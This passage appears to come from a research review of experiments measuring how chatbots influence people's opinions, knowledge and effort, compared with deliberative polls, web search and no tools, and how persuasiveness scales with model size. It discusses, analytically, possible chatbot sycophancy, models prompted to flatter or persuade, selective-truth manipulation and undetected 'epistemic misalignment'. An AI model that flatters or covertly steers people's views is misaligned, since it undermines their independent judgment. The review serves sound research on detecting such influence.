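For the AI side, they recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, chatted with one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the topic they had rated, and the rest, the control group, talked about travel.

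The researchers wanted to measure the models' ordinary influence, so they did not ask the models to persuade anyone. In the main group, a model's only special instruction was not to reveal its name or maker. Participants could explore the topic as they liked, and they sent an average of 6.6 messages over ten minutes. About 44 per cent said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views.

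### What the comparison found

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in support after the AI conversations with that in the original poll. Proposals that gained more support in the polls tended to gain more after the conversations. The *p*-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least this strong. The *p*-value was 0.02 for the 29 proposals on American policy and 0.01 for the 36 on chatbots. The control group showed no clear association, with *p*-values of 0.46 and 0.26.

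If the tests treated every proposal as a separate observation, both of these *p*-values correspond to a correlation of about 0.4, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The poll results would then account for less than a fifth of the variation between proposals in the AI conversations. The estimate would change if the tests allowed for similar results among proposals on the same topic. The researchers point out that the true relationship may also be stronger, because random error in both sets of averages tends to weaken the measured correlation.

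The polls and the conversations differed more clearly in their effect on disagreement. On the American policy questions, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls (*p* = 0.02). It widened by 0.03 points after the AI conversations, a change that chance could easily produce (*p* = 0.71). The overall spread of opinion (its standard deviation) fell by 0.13 in the polls but rose by about 0.1 after the conversations. That rise was statistically significant on its own but not relative to the control group (*p* = 0.07).

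Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the explanation may be sycophancy, with chatbots telling users what they want to hear more than a person with opposing politics would. A simpler possibility is that people in the polls had to talk with supporters of the other party, while people in the AI experiment never met any.

However, a lack of convergence does not necessarily indicate bad influence. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a study of several deliberation events, found that opinions consistently converged in the control groups, while deliberating groups converged on some issues and diverged on others. If people can converge without deliberating, convergence is a poor test of whether they have deliberated well.

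The six models had similar effects. Hewitt and colleagues tested for differences on each of the 12 topics and found one, on emissions targets (*p* = 0.01), which was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. Twelve tests of identical models would produce at least one result that strong about 11 per cent of the time. But participants rated the DeepSeek model as accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and GPT-5 significantly lower than other models on most of these qualities. People's impressions of a model may therefore be a poor guide to how much it influences them.

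### How much the agreement proves

A correlation can be perfect despite a steady push in one direction. Suppose average support for four proposals changed by −0.4, 0, +0.4 and +0.8 points in the polls, and by half as much (−0.2, 0, +0.2 and +0.4) after conversations with an adviser. The correlation is 1. If the adviser also encourages people to say yes to everything, adding half a point each time, the changes after the conversations become +0.3, +0.5, +0.7 and +0.9. The correlation is still 1, even though support for the first proposal now rises after the conversations and fell in the polls.

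A straight line fitted to the same data would expose the push:

change after AI conversation = *a* + *b* × change in the poll + remainder.

Here *a* is the constant push (0.5 in the example) and *b* is how far people move for each point of movement in the poll (also 0.5). The remainder shows which proposals don't fit the pattern. But fitting a line would not reveal an adviser's bias if it matched the direction poll participants had moved. For example, if participants had become keener on solar power after hearing from experts, an adviser that favoured solar power would produce the same change without giving anyone a good reason.

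Kroner Dale and colleagues acknowledge that a model could move people in the right direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side, and that their results do not show which features of the conversations changed people's minds. They therefore want developers to use the benchmark alongside tests of whether a model improves people's factual beliefs and represents different viewpoints fairly.

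Researchers know more about how discussion changes minds in face-to-face groups. *Beyond Polarization* studied one event with 617 people in 116 groups and linked opinion changes to 6,232 statements from the discussions, classified with the help of a language model. Groups tended to move towards the positions their members had spoken in favour of, and the link was stronger when speakers justified their views well, but not when their arguments were new. This gives some support to the assumption that deliberation works through good reasons, though social pressure may also explain some of the movement.

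The travel conversation was not a complete control either. The control participants spent their ten minutes on travel, so they had little occasion to think about the issue. Comparison with them therefore cannot rule out that people changed their views by thinking about the issue on their own, though Hewitt and colleagues take it to do so. An arm with a writing exercise, like the one in Li and colleagues' study, would have tested that possibility.

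The polls and the AI experiment also involved different people, and the polls took place between 2019 and 2023, while the experiment tested models released in 2025. Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration and some other issues because the relevant facts had changed too much, and they expect that many of the questions they kept will soon need new polls. The 36 proposals about chatbots are a particular concern because poll participants discussed them in 2023, when most people had little experience of the technology. The models may also have learned about the polls' published results in training, which could by itself produce some agreement.

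It is also unclear how stable the standard is. Kroner Dale and colleagues note that the benchmark depends on the assumption that a different random sample of people would have changed their minds in roughly the same way. Experts also had to choose what went into the briefing materials, and nobody can make that choice with complete neutrality. All the participants were American, and people from other political traditions might not accept the poll as a model of good influence.

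Kroner Dale and colleagues find the similarity between the six models encouraging. It would be more encouraging if the models were independent, but Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier research in which the political biases of different models were highly correlated. Comparing the six models with each other can't reveal a bias they all share. The comparison was also not very precise, because only about 43 people discussed any one topic with any one model. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, which is a guess, the difference between two models on a single proposal would have a margin of error of about 0.6 points.

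The experiment provides even less evidence about what happens as models become more capable. All six models came from a single generation and were well behind the frontier by late 2026. Some were lighter than others, but each came from a different company with its own post-training, so any effect of capability would be mixed up with those differences. Detecting a trend would require models that differ more in capability and are otherwise as similar as possible.

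A trial with all four assistance levels would avoid several of these problems. In its AI-free arm, people read a balanced briefing and discuss the question in groups, which is close to a deliberative poll. Letting them question experts would bring it closer. The standard would then come from the same population in the same month as the AI results. Every arm would also include group discussion, so it could no longer explain why party gaps narrowed in one arm and not in another.

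The search-only arm would show whether people who look things up themselves move as far towards the standard as people with an adviser do. The weaker-model arm would show whether influence moves away from the standard as advisers improve. If *a* in the equation above were close to zero with the weaker model and half a point with the frontier adviser, that would be a reason to look for capability-dependent steering. DeliberationBench in its present form could not have found this difference.

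A departure from the standard isn't always bad. Hewitt and colleagues point out that an AI might influence people better than a poll does, for instance by supplying a fact that the briefing left out. They recommend investigating large differences one at a time, and would worry most about those that benefit the company that made the model. Because a difference can be an improvement, Kroner Dale and colleagues don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They treat a correlation of zero or below as a warning, but don't claim that a perfect correlation would be ideal.

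### Other stand-ins for the expert

Researchers could instead test the parts of a moral question that have factual answers. The dementia question depends partly on what the law permits, how doctors assess a patient's wishes and how often people withdraw such requests while they still can. Experts can check what participants believe about each of these, which is ordinary sandwiching applied to part of the problem. This would catch an adviser that misleads people about the facts, but not one that manipulates them by telling the truth selectively. Davidson admits that his detectors would also miss this kind of manipulation. His example is an AI that tries to undermine a group by never saying anything positive about it. He suggests looking for such patterns statistically across many responses, since no single response would reveal them. A factual test also can't show which of two people reasoned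 better if they agree on every fact and still vote differently.

Researchers could also ask participants later whether they still stand by their conclusions, ideally after showing them the best case for the other side and anything the adviser left out. This test follows the definition of steering most closely. Researchers can remove the adviser before asking, so that it doesn't guide the reflection, but they can't undo how it taught participants to see the question. People may also stand by a conclusion because they have defended it in front of others. In a later comment, Dai describes morality as largely a status game that few people would admit to playing, which is another reason to be cautious about what participants report.

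*AI for AI for epistemics*, a Forethought article about AI tools that help people find out what is true, treats judging by what people approve of as a central problem. It argues that people are poor judges, in the moment, of whether a conceptual clarification is "actually clarifying, rather than just satisfying". Developers who reward an AI for answers that people find helpful could therefore end up making it more persuasive instead of more accurate. The article calls one possible result "epistemic misalignment", in which powerful tools steer people's thinking away from the truth without anyone noticing.

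Experts could also grade an AI's reasoning without grading its conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers assess AIs for competence, whatever position the AIs defend, and that the AIs they rate highly then assess the next generation. The plan depends on people recognising philosophy better than their own, as readers can when they admire work they could not have written. He concedes that people may be unable to do this beyond some level, and that the best possible follower of Kant might reason as well as the best possible utilitarian, in which case opposite conclusions would receive equally high grades. Using AIs as graders adds the risk that small errors in the first judges will grow with each generation, which *AI for AI for epistemics* describes as a regress.

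Grading the quality of a discussion has a similar problem. *Can LLMs deliberate?* compared groups of language models with groups of people and found that high-quality discussions could have very different dynamics. The models' groups had far less diversity of perspective (6.5 against 18.8 on the study's measure). People's views drew closer together as they deliberated, while the models' views spread further apart. The models were talking to each other, so the result doesn't show what happens to a person with an adviser. It is relevant, though, to Kroner Dale and colleagues' plan to test new models on simulated users and run an experiment with real people only when the simulation gives an unusual result. For that plan to work, the simulated users would first have to change their minds as people do.

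Dai doubts that any procedure can serve as the standard yet. He thinks people would first need an account of the right way to deliberate about values that is convincing enough for everyone to accept, and that this would take a breakthrough in understanding what philosophy is and how it makes progress. In the comments on *AI for AI for epistemics*, one of its writers gave a more modest answer to a similar challenge, arguing that partial measures can improve the odds without making anyone confident that the problem is solved, and that even a complete theory of philosophy would not help people who didn't care about doing philosophy well. The challenger was not satisfied and asked for articles of this kind to state plainly how much risk would remain, so that company leaders and voters don't mistake a partial measure for a solution.

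## Comparing no tools, web search and chatbots

Researchers have compared chatbots with search engines using tests of factual knowledge, one of the stand-ins for a moral answer key. A few experiments have also included people with no tools. According to a review by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute, the comparison matters because AI's effect on how well informed people are depends on how good its information is relative to the sources they would otherwise use.

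### The UK trials

*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. In the main trial, 1,147 people in the UK researched political topics. The researchers randomly assigned 563 to use a search engine and 584 to use a chatbot (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or a model from Mistral).

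Participants first rated true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). They then researched two of these topics, chosen at random, and rated all the statements again. Ratings for the other two topics show how much people's answers change when they answer the same questions twice without doing research in between. These ratings are a kind of baseline without tools, but a weaker one than an AI-free arm, whose members would spend the research time thinking about the question.

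People who know more about a topic should agree more with the true statements and less with the false ones. Luettgau and colleagues therefore looked at the gap between the two sets of ratings:

gain from research = change in the gap on researched topics − change in the gap on other topics.

The average gain was 0.26 on the scale of the statistical model, not in points on the rating scale. It was 0.02 higher with a chatbot than with a search engine (roughly 0.27 against 0.25), and the pattern was similar for all three chatbots. Chatbot users also finished sooner, taking an average of 17.9 minutes compared with 19.8 for search engine users.

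An experiment that finds no clear difference between two methods may be too small or noisy to detect one. An equivalence test therefore requires evidence that any difference is too small to matter. Before seeing the data, researchers choose a range of differences they would consider negligible, in this case −0.05 to 0.05. They then calculate an interval that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true difference, given their model. If the whole interval is inside the range, they can treat the methods as equal for practical purposes. If it is wholly outside, the methods differ by enough to matter. If it is only partly inside, the result is inconclusive.

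The interval in this trial ran from −0.09 to 0.13, so it extends beyond the range at both ends. Luettgau and colleagues count it in favour of equality that the interval encloses the range, but the usual rule requires the reverse. The data are still compatible with a chatbot advantage of 0.13, which is half the average gain from research, or a disadvantage of 0.09, about a third of it. To fit inside the range around an estimate of 0.02, the interval could extend only 0.03 on either side instead of 0.11. Since intervals narrow with the square root of the number of participants, that would take about

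(0.11 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 13

times as many people, or roughly 15,000. The trial makes a large difference between chatbots and search unlikely, but it does not establish that they inform people equally well.

Other evidence from the trial is mixed. A statistical model that ignored which tool people had used fitted the data as well as one that took it into account, which supports the view that chatbots and search had equal effects. But the paper's chart shows larger average changes for chatbots. Agreement with true statements rose by 0.13 points and agreement with false ones fell by 0.18 in the chatbot arm, compared with 0.08 and 0.10 in the search arm.

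Parts of the answer key are also doubtful. One of the "true" statements is that renewables provide half of UK energy, which is about right for electricity but not for energy as a whole. One of the "false" statements is that some scientists have claimed lockdowns had a minimal effect on death rates, but several published studies have made that claim. Participants who researched these points carefully would have lost marks. Participants in both arms were given the same statements, so these errors are more likely to have hidden a difference between the arms than to have created one.

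### Changes of opinion after research

Participants also rated statements of opinion, such as whether prisons should rehabilitate offenders or punish them. Their views shifted in a progressive direction by 0.23 more on the topics they researched than on the other topics (interval 0.13 to 0.33). The difference between chatbots and search was again 0.02 (interval −0.12 to 0.16).

In this trial, people who talked to a chatbot became more progressive, while their views on other topics did not shift in the same way. People who used a search engine moved almost as far in the same direction, so whatever moved them was available without a chatbot. Without the search arm, researchers could easily have concluded that the chatbot had steered people, because several earlier studies had found that chatbots lean to the left.

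It is easy to make the same mistake with the institute's survey of 2,499 UK adults, taken just after the July 2024 general election. Among people who had used a chatbot to look up politics and felt that it had influenced them politically, 63 per cent said it had made them more liberal and 37 per cent more conservative. These figures alone don't establish that chatbots have a political lean, because the institute did not ask the equivalent question about search engines.

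The search arm does not explain why opinions moved. Participants may have learned facts that favour progressive policies, or become more sympathetic to a problem by reading about it for ten minutes. Chatbots and search engines could also share a lean, because chatbots learn largely from the kinds of text that search engines find, and subtracting one arm's result from the other's would then cancel it out. A search-only arm can therefore show what a chatbot adds to search, but not whether either source is fair. The claim that chatbots add nothing is also uncertain here, because the interval includes an extra shift of up to 0.16, about two-thirds of the average movement.

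The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* lists further limits. The trials covered one country and one election, and tested a few models in short sessions. Model behaviour also changes with each release. All three chatbots date from 2024 and are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Chatbots told to persuade or flatter

A separate trial with 1,711 people used GPT-4o throughout and varied only its instructions. Some participants talked to the ordinary version. Others talked to a sycophantic version, instructed to treat the user as an expert and say what the user wanted to hear, or a persuasive version, instructed to argue for one of two opposing sets of views, picked at random for each topic. The special instructions made no detectable difference to knowledge (estimate 0.03, interval −0.06 to 0.12). Luettgau and colleagues report similar results for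 opinions and conclude that these chatbots did not change people's views more than the ordinary one did.

That conclusion goes further than the test. The persuasive chatbot could use only accurate information and logical arguments, so there was little reason to expect it to spread false beliefs. Its effect on opinions would have been hard to see because its direction was random. Suppose it moved people by 0.4 points towards whatever it argued for. Half of them would move 0.4 points in the progressive direction and half 0.4 points in the conservative direction, giving an average of

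(0.4 − 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.

The statistical model that Luettgau and colleagues describe has no term for the side the chatbot took, so the analysis could show no effect even if every participant had adopted the chatbot's position. The sycophantic version poses much the same problem, since it would reinforce opposite views in progressives and conservatives. To measure this kind of influence, researchers have to compare the change in each person's views with the direction the chatbot pushed. Other experiments have found large effects from chatbots told to persuade. The Carnegie Endowment cites a project with 19 models and more than 700 political issues in which prompting and post-training made the models significantly more persuasive but also less accurate.

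### Experiments with an arm that had no help

Taylor and Richey's *AI chatbots and political learning* comes closer to the lower levels of the four-level design. In two nationally representative US survey experiments, one on crime rates and one on vaccine safety, they randomly assigned people to use ChatGPT, use Google or get no help. People who used ChatGPT learned more than those without help and felt confident in what they had learned. On both topics, though, they did not differ substantially from Google users in learning or confidence.

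Results from the Google arm suggest that most of the benefit comes from being able to look things up. Taylor and Richey also found that people had a better understanding of the content they researched when they used ChatGPT than when they used Google, so whether the two tools are equally helpful depends partly on what researchers measure.

People using Google and people using ChatGPT may also see different facts. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher reduced this difference by building a chatbot that could draw on California's official voter guide. Around the November 2024 election, they gave some voters the chatbot and others an ordinary digital version of the guide, then asked them questions about the state's referendums. Voters with the chatbot answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident. Both groups had access to the official information, so much of the benefit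 probably came from being able to ask for it in conversation. Bowman and colleagues saw the opposite effect on overconfidence when people answered exam questions with a model's help.

Other results favour search. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, a Science News article, reports a study in which people who used a traditional search engine gained deeper knowledge than people who used a chatbot. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, 922 people in the United States and India received political news through Google News or GPT-4o in several formats. Those with GPT-4o reported learning more but were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they used it as a chatbot.

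GPT-4o was also one of the chatbots in the UK trial, where belief in false statements fell. But the UK participants researched a set topic at length while the others were getting news, and a chatbot may handle an established topic better than a recent event. The experiment with 922 people also shows why a trial shouldn't rely on asking participants how much they have learned, since the chatbot would have ranked first on that measure.

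### AI inside the search engine

The search arm in these experiments is meant to show what people can find out without AI, but search engines now often put an AI-written summary above or among their results. CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered American voters. Only 15 per cent planned to ask a chatbot for political information, but a much larger share was likely to come across AI-written answers while searching.

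In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on four publicly debated health issues. Some pages had no AI summary. The others had one at the top or in the middle that stressed either benefits or harms. The table shows, in standard deviations, how far the answers of people who saw a summary differed from those of people who saw none.

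| Outcome | After a summary stressing benefits | After a summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intended behaviour | +0.09 (not significant) | −0.21 |
| Support for policies | +0.04 (not significant) | −0.23 |

The attitudes of people who read opposite summaries ended up about half a standard deviation apart, a large difference for a short text they hadn't asked for. The effects on behaviour and policy support were clear only for summaries about harms, but the difference in strength between harm and benefit summaries could be due to chance. Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. Summaries about benefits changed attitudes more among people who knew little about the issue and among people who trusted AI.

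Xu and colleagues wrote summaries that took a side, so their experiment measures susceptibility, meaning how far a slanted summary can move people, whether or not real summaries are slanted. Their participants also looked at a page they were given instead of searching for themselves. But a summary may be slanted even when nobody asks for it to be. PsyPost's *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* reports an experiment in which 1,912 people read short accounts of two historical events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919. AI-written accounts subtly shifted their opinions, and the researchers were interested in both the bias a model picks up from its training text and the bias a user requests.

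For a graded comparison, AI summaries in the search-only arm would blur the step from search to chatbot. In the invented example about dementia, 56 per cent of the search-only panel and 64 per cent of the panel with a weaker model voted yes, a step of 8 points. If AI summaries in the search results had moved another 4 per cent of the search-only panel to yes, the step would have shrunk to

64 − (56 + 4) = 4 percentage points,

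and the chatbot would have seemed half as influential. That is why the search-only arm excludes such summaries.

AI summaries in search results vary by engine and query and can change over time, so researchers can't measure them once and correct for them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that Google's summaries challenged false narratives most of the time, while those in Microsoft's Bing usually failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Each engine showed summaries for only some queries, and the rates differed between engines. After NPR told Microsoft which queries had failed, Bing no longer showed summaries for them. Two people in the same arm could therefore receive different amounts of AI help, and an engine's summaries could change during a trial.

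Web search results depend partly on what the searcher already believes. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies showing that people's beliefs shape their search terms. Search engines return results that match those terms, so people change their minds less than they would after seeing a wider range of results. Someone who opposes advance requests, for example, might search for cases of abuse and find many. The effect also appeared with ChatGPT and AI-powered Bing. An adviser that raises considerations the user did not ask about could therefore change people's minds more than search does, even if it does not steer them toward a particular view.

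### The MIT essay study

Tests of knowledge reveal little about how hard people have thought. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this more directly in *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a preprint from the MIT Media Lab. They divided 54 people into three groups of 18, who wrote essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tools. Each participant used the same tool for three sessions of the four-month study. The researchers used an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, to measure how strongly activity in different regions was connected.

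Brain connectivity was generally weaker the more help people had. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. In a final session with 18 of the participants, those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had used no tools wrote with it. Connectivity in the former ChatGPT users did not fully recover to the level expected of unaided writers. Kosmyna and colleagues called this effect "cognitive debt", meaning that saving effort now causes harm later.

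The study became widely known, and Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) examined its methods in detail in *Commentary on Kosmyna et al. (2025)*. They calculated that a study of this design would need about 159 people to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Many researchers accept an 80 per cent chance, but even that would take roughly 100 people by the same method, far more than the study's 54. Some of the results for particular essay topics came from only two to four essays per group.

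The brain measurements have further problems. Kosmyna and colleagues ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without explaining how they chose them or fully describing how they corrected for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 tests had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, about 50 would come out positive even if the tools had no effect. The study also counted a connection as significant if it was stronger in one group than in another, so a group with fewer significant connections didn't necessarily have weak brain activity overall. The order of the groups also varied, with the ChatGPT group showing stronger connectivity than the search group in some frequency bands.

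Stanković and colleagues also point out that weaker connectivity needn't mean less thinking, since people may have shifted their attention, changed strategy or felt less motivated. ChatGPT users may have struggled to quote their essays because ChatGPT wrote the sentences, which may also have been more complex and so harder to remember. The search group quoted their essays about as well as people without tools. That counts against the idea that more help always adds to the debt, though with 18 people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate loss.

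The final session is the weakest part of the study. Participants wrote on prompts they had seen before, and no comparison group wrote on a familiar prompt while keeping its old tool. A change in their brain activity could therefore come from the new tool, familiarity with the topic or practice. The preprint also reports the quoting results in opposite directions in two places. The study is at best suggestive evidence about lasting effects. Its research question is still a good one, and its three groups correspond to the no-AI, search and chatbot levels of the graded design.

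### What happens when the help stops

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested after-effects with many more people, recruiting 1,222 Americans for three experiments. In each experiment, half or slightly more of the participants could use GPT-5 while solving a series of problems, and the rest worked alone. In the two experiments on fractions, the chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants could skip any problem and lost nothing by answering wrongly, so a skip was a sign that someone had chosen not to try.

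The table shows the results on the three final problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved, after AI help | Solved, no earlier help | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no earlier help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 307 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The large gap in the original fractions experiment is partly an artefact of how Liu and colleagues excluded participants. They removed people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. The exclusions, which also covered people who failed an attention check, removed 41 of the 163 people who worked alone and only 6 of the 191 with AI. The improved version screened people with a test before the chatbot appeared, and the exclusion rates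 were then similar. The gap in correct answers shrank from 16 points to 6 but remained statistically significant, while the difference in skipping did not.

The way people used the chatbot seems to matter. In the improved experiment, 61 per cent of those with AI said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, compared with 76 per cent for people who had asked for hints and 89 per cent for people who had ignored the chatbot. The three groups had done about equally well on the initial test. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start.

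"Impairment" may also be too strong a word for the drop in performance. People who worked alone had just practised on 11 or 12 fraction problems, while many of those with AI had practised on few or none, so the AI group might have done worse simply because they had learned less. Missing practice is bad for a student, but it doesn't mean their ability to think has weakened. Lost practice explains the skipping less well, especially in the reading experiment, where there was little to learn between one passage and the next. Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that ordinary effort starts to feel like too much.

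None of the three experiments included a web search condition, so they can't show whether AI has a stronger after-effect than other kinds of help. They also measured performance only within the same short session. The evidence for longer periods is less controlled. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. But many other things affected education over those ten years, including the pandemic.

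### Measuring effort in deliberation

Time is the easiest measure of effort but a poor one. Chatbot users in the UK trial spent about 10 per cent less time than people with a search engine, with no visible loss of knowledge. They may have thought less, or they may just have opened fewer useless pages. Records of what people ask are more informative. A panel member who asks the adviser which side is right is using it differently from one who asks for the strongest objection to her own view, even if both send six messages.

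Stanković and colleagues argue that understanding an essay's argument matters more than being able to quote from it. Similarly, understanding the reasons for a moral conclusion matters more than being able to repeat it. Researchers could take the adviser away and ask each participant to give her reasons, state the best case for the other side and apply her view to a new example. If a participant still supports advance requests but can no longer say why, she probably deferred to the adviser instead of weighing its reasons.

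The after-effects complicate this test. Someone who has just lost a chatbot may write a short answer because she is less willing to try, even if she reasoned carefully an hour earlier. People in the AI arms would then seem more deferential than they were. In their improved experiment, Liu and colleagues gave people who worked alone a sidebar with solved examples and removed it when they removed the chatbot, so both groups lost something. That controls for the interruption but not for the habit of getting quick answers. A break before the test might help, though nobody has measured how long the effect lasts.

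### The order of conditions

Stanković and colleagues recommend that future essay studies compare each person's results under different conditions, because people differ so much in writing ability. This crossover design needs fewer participants than one that compares separate groups. Researchers usually have half the participants start with one condition and half with the other, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

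Balancing the order doesn't help if one condition affects the next more than the reverse. Suppose people score 70 out of 100 for explaining their views without help and 80 with an adviser, and that using the adviser first lowers a later unaided score by 6. Half the participants do the unaided task first and score 70, while the other half do it second and score 64. The average unaided score is

(70 + 64) ÷ 2 = 67,

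so the adviser appears to add 13 points when it really adds 10. The fixed order in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, with the model first and alone afterwards, raises a similar problem. Practice may have lifted the unaided scores, but the loss of persistence that Liu and colleagues describe would have lowered them.

On moral questions, people also remember the arguments from earlier conditions. Once a panel member has heard an adviser's best case for advance requests, she can't deliberate on that question as if she hadn't. Using a different question for each condition avoids this, but she may still have adopted the adviser's way of weighing considerations, or stopped expecting to work things out for herself.

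It is safer to give each person only one assistance level and to record their views before they receive any help. Comparing their later answers with those earlier ones recovers some of the precision a crossover would have provided. Luettgau and colleagues did this in the UK trials. Each participant used a single tool throughout, so carry-over was possible only from the topics they had researched to the ones they had not.

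## Comparing persuasion by weaker and stronger models

Most of the experiments with search engines used a single chatbot or several of similar ability, so they provide little evidence about the last step in the four-level design, from a weaker model to a frontier adviser. Persuasion experiments cover that step better. Researchers tell models of different sizes and ages to argue for an assigned position, then measure how far people move towards it.

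### Written messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, compared 24 language models of very different sizes. The models wrote 720 messages of about 150 to 250 words, each arguing for a position on one of ten American policy issues. The open models, which researchers can download and retrain, all received the same post-training, so they differed mainly in size. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read a message by a model, a message by a person or no message, and asked how much they agreed with the position.

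Larger models were more persuasive, but the returns to size diminished sharply. An average-sized model in the sample, with about 38 billion parameters, moved readers 5.8 percentage points towards its position. The effect rose by 1.26 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of the parameter count, so a tenfold increase in size added

1.26 × ln 10 ≈ 2.9 points.

Growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore increased persuasiveness as much as growing from 100 billion to 1 trillion, which adds a hundred times as many parameters. Two frontier models of the time, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters.

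To find out why larger models were more persuasive, Hackenburg and colleagues scored the messages on features such as length, readability and emotional language. Only task completion, meaning whether a message was coherent, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side, reliably predicted persuasiveness. After the researchers adjusted for it, model size no longer made a significant difference. The frontier models already scored perfectly on task completion, so the researchers expected little further gain in persuasiveness from making models larger.

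This analysis was unplanned, and 24 models are not many for separating two features that tend to rise together. Still, it gives reason for caution about using a very weak model as a comparison. If the weaker adviser wanders off the subject, the frontier adviser will have more influence simply because it makes sense, and we would learn little about differences between advisers people might actually use.

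### Conversations with 19 models

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), UK adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, so the model could answer objections, which a written message can't do. This is the study described in the FAR.AI talk. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part in more than one, so the number of different people was 42,357.

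The researchers told each model which position to argue for and gave it one of eight persuasion strategies at random. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, talked to the model for an average of nine minutes and rated their agreement again. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. It is measured towards the assigned position, so the effects of arguing for opposite sides don't cancel out, whereas they could have in the UK trial of a persuasive chatbot.

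Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. The ceiling that the 2024 study predicted for written messages may therefore not apply to an adviser people can talk to.

To compare the models, the researchers used effective compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a model's initial training. It depends on both the size of the model and the amount of text it learned from. The figures for the open models match a common approximation:

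compute = 6 × parameters × tokens,

where tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives 7.2 × 10²³ operations. That is about twice the figure for a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, so the smaller model had the larger training run. Companies such as OpenAI don't publish these numbers, so the researchers relied on outside estimates for their models. The estimate for GPT-4.5 comes partly from remarks by industry insiders.

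They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute:

persuasive effect = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute).

The logarithm rises by 1 whenever compute grows tenfold, so *b* is the number of percentage points each tenfold increase adds. The researchers also tried a flexible curve, which did not predict the results significantly better. These estimates leave out the versions the researchers had trained specifically to persuade.

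| Models | Points added by ten times the compute | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |
| Open models with identical post-training | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 |
| Models with their developers' own post-training | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 |

The second row best isolates the effect of scale. Compute grew about 5,000-fold from the smallest to the largest open model in the first experiment, or 3.7 tenfold increases. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase, that adds 6.8 points, which is large compared with the study's average effect of 9.4 points.

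The third row covers the kind of model people normally use. Its interval is wide enough to include both no gain from scale and a gain as large as in the other rows. A direct comparison suggests that the slope is 1.39 points shallower than for the open models (interval 0.11 to 2.72). But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and it involved only a few developer models. They had to estimate the compute for most of these.

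### Post-training against scale

The third experiment shows why developers' models don't fall neatly on a line. The table compares four of these models with no extra training in persuasion.

| Model | Estimated compute, relative to GPT-4o | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 1 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.5 | 10.51 |
| Grok 3 | 12 | 9.05 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 1 | 8.62 |

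With 12 times the compute of either version of GPT-4o, Grok 3 should have been about 1.7 points more persuasive than both, based on the trend line for all models. It was 0.4 points more persuasive than the older version and 2.7 points less persuasive than the newer one.

Hackenburg and colleagues take the two versions of GPT-4o to be equal in scale and to differ only in OpenAI's post-training. In the table they are 3.1 points apart. The gap is 3.5 points if it includes conversations in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training. To gain 3.5 points from scale alone, at 1.59 points for each tenfold increase, a developer would need

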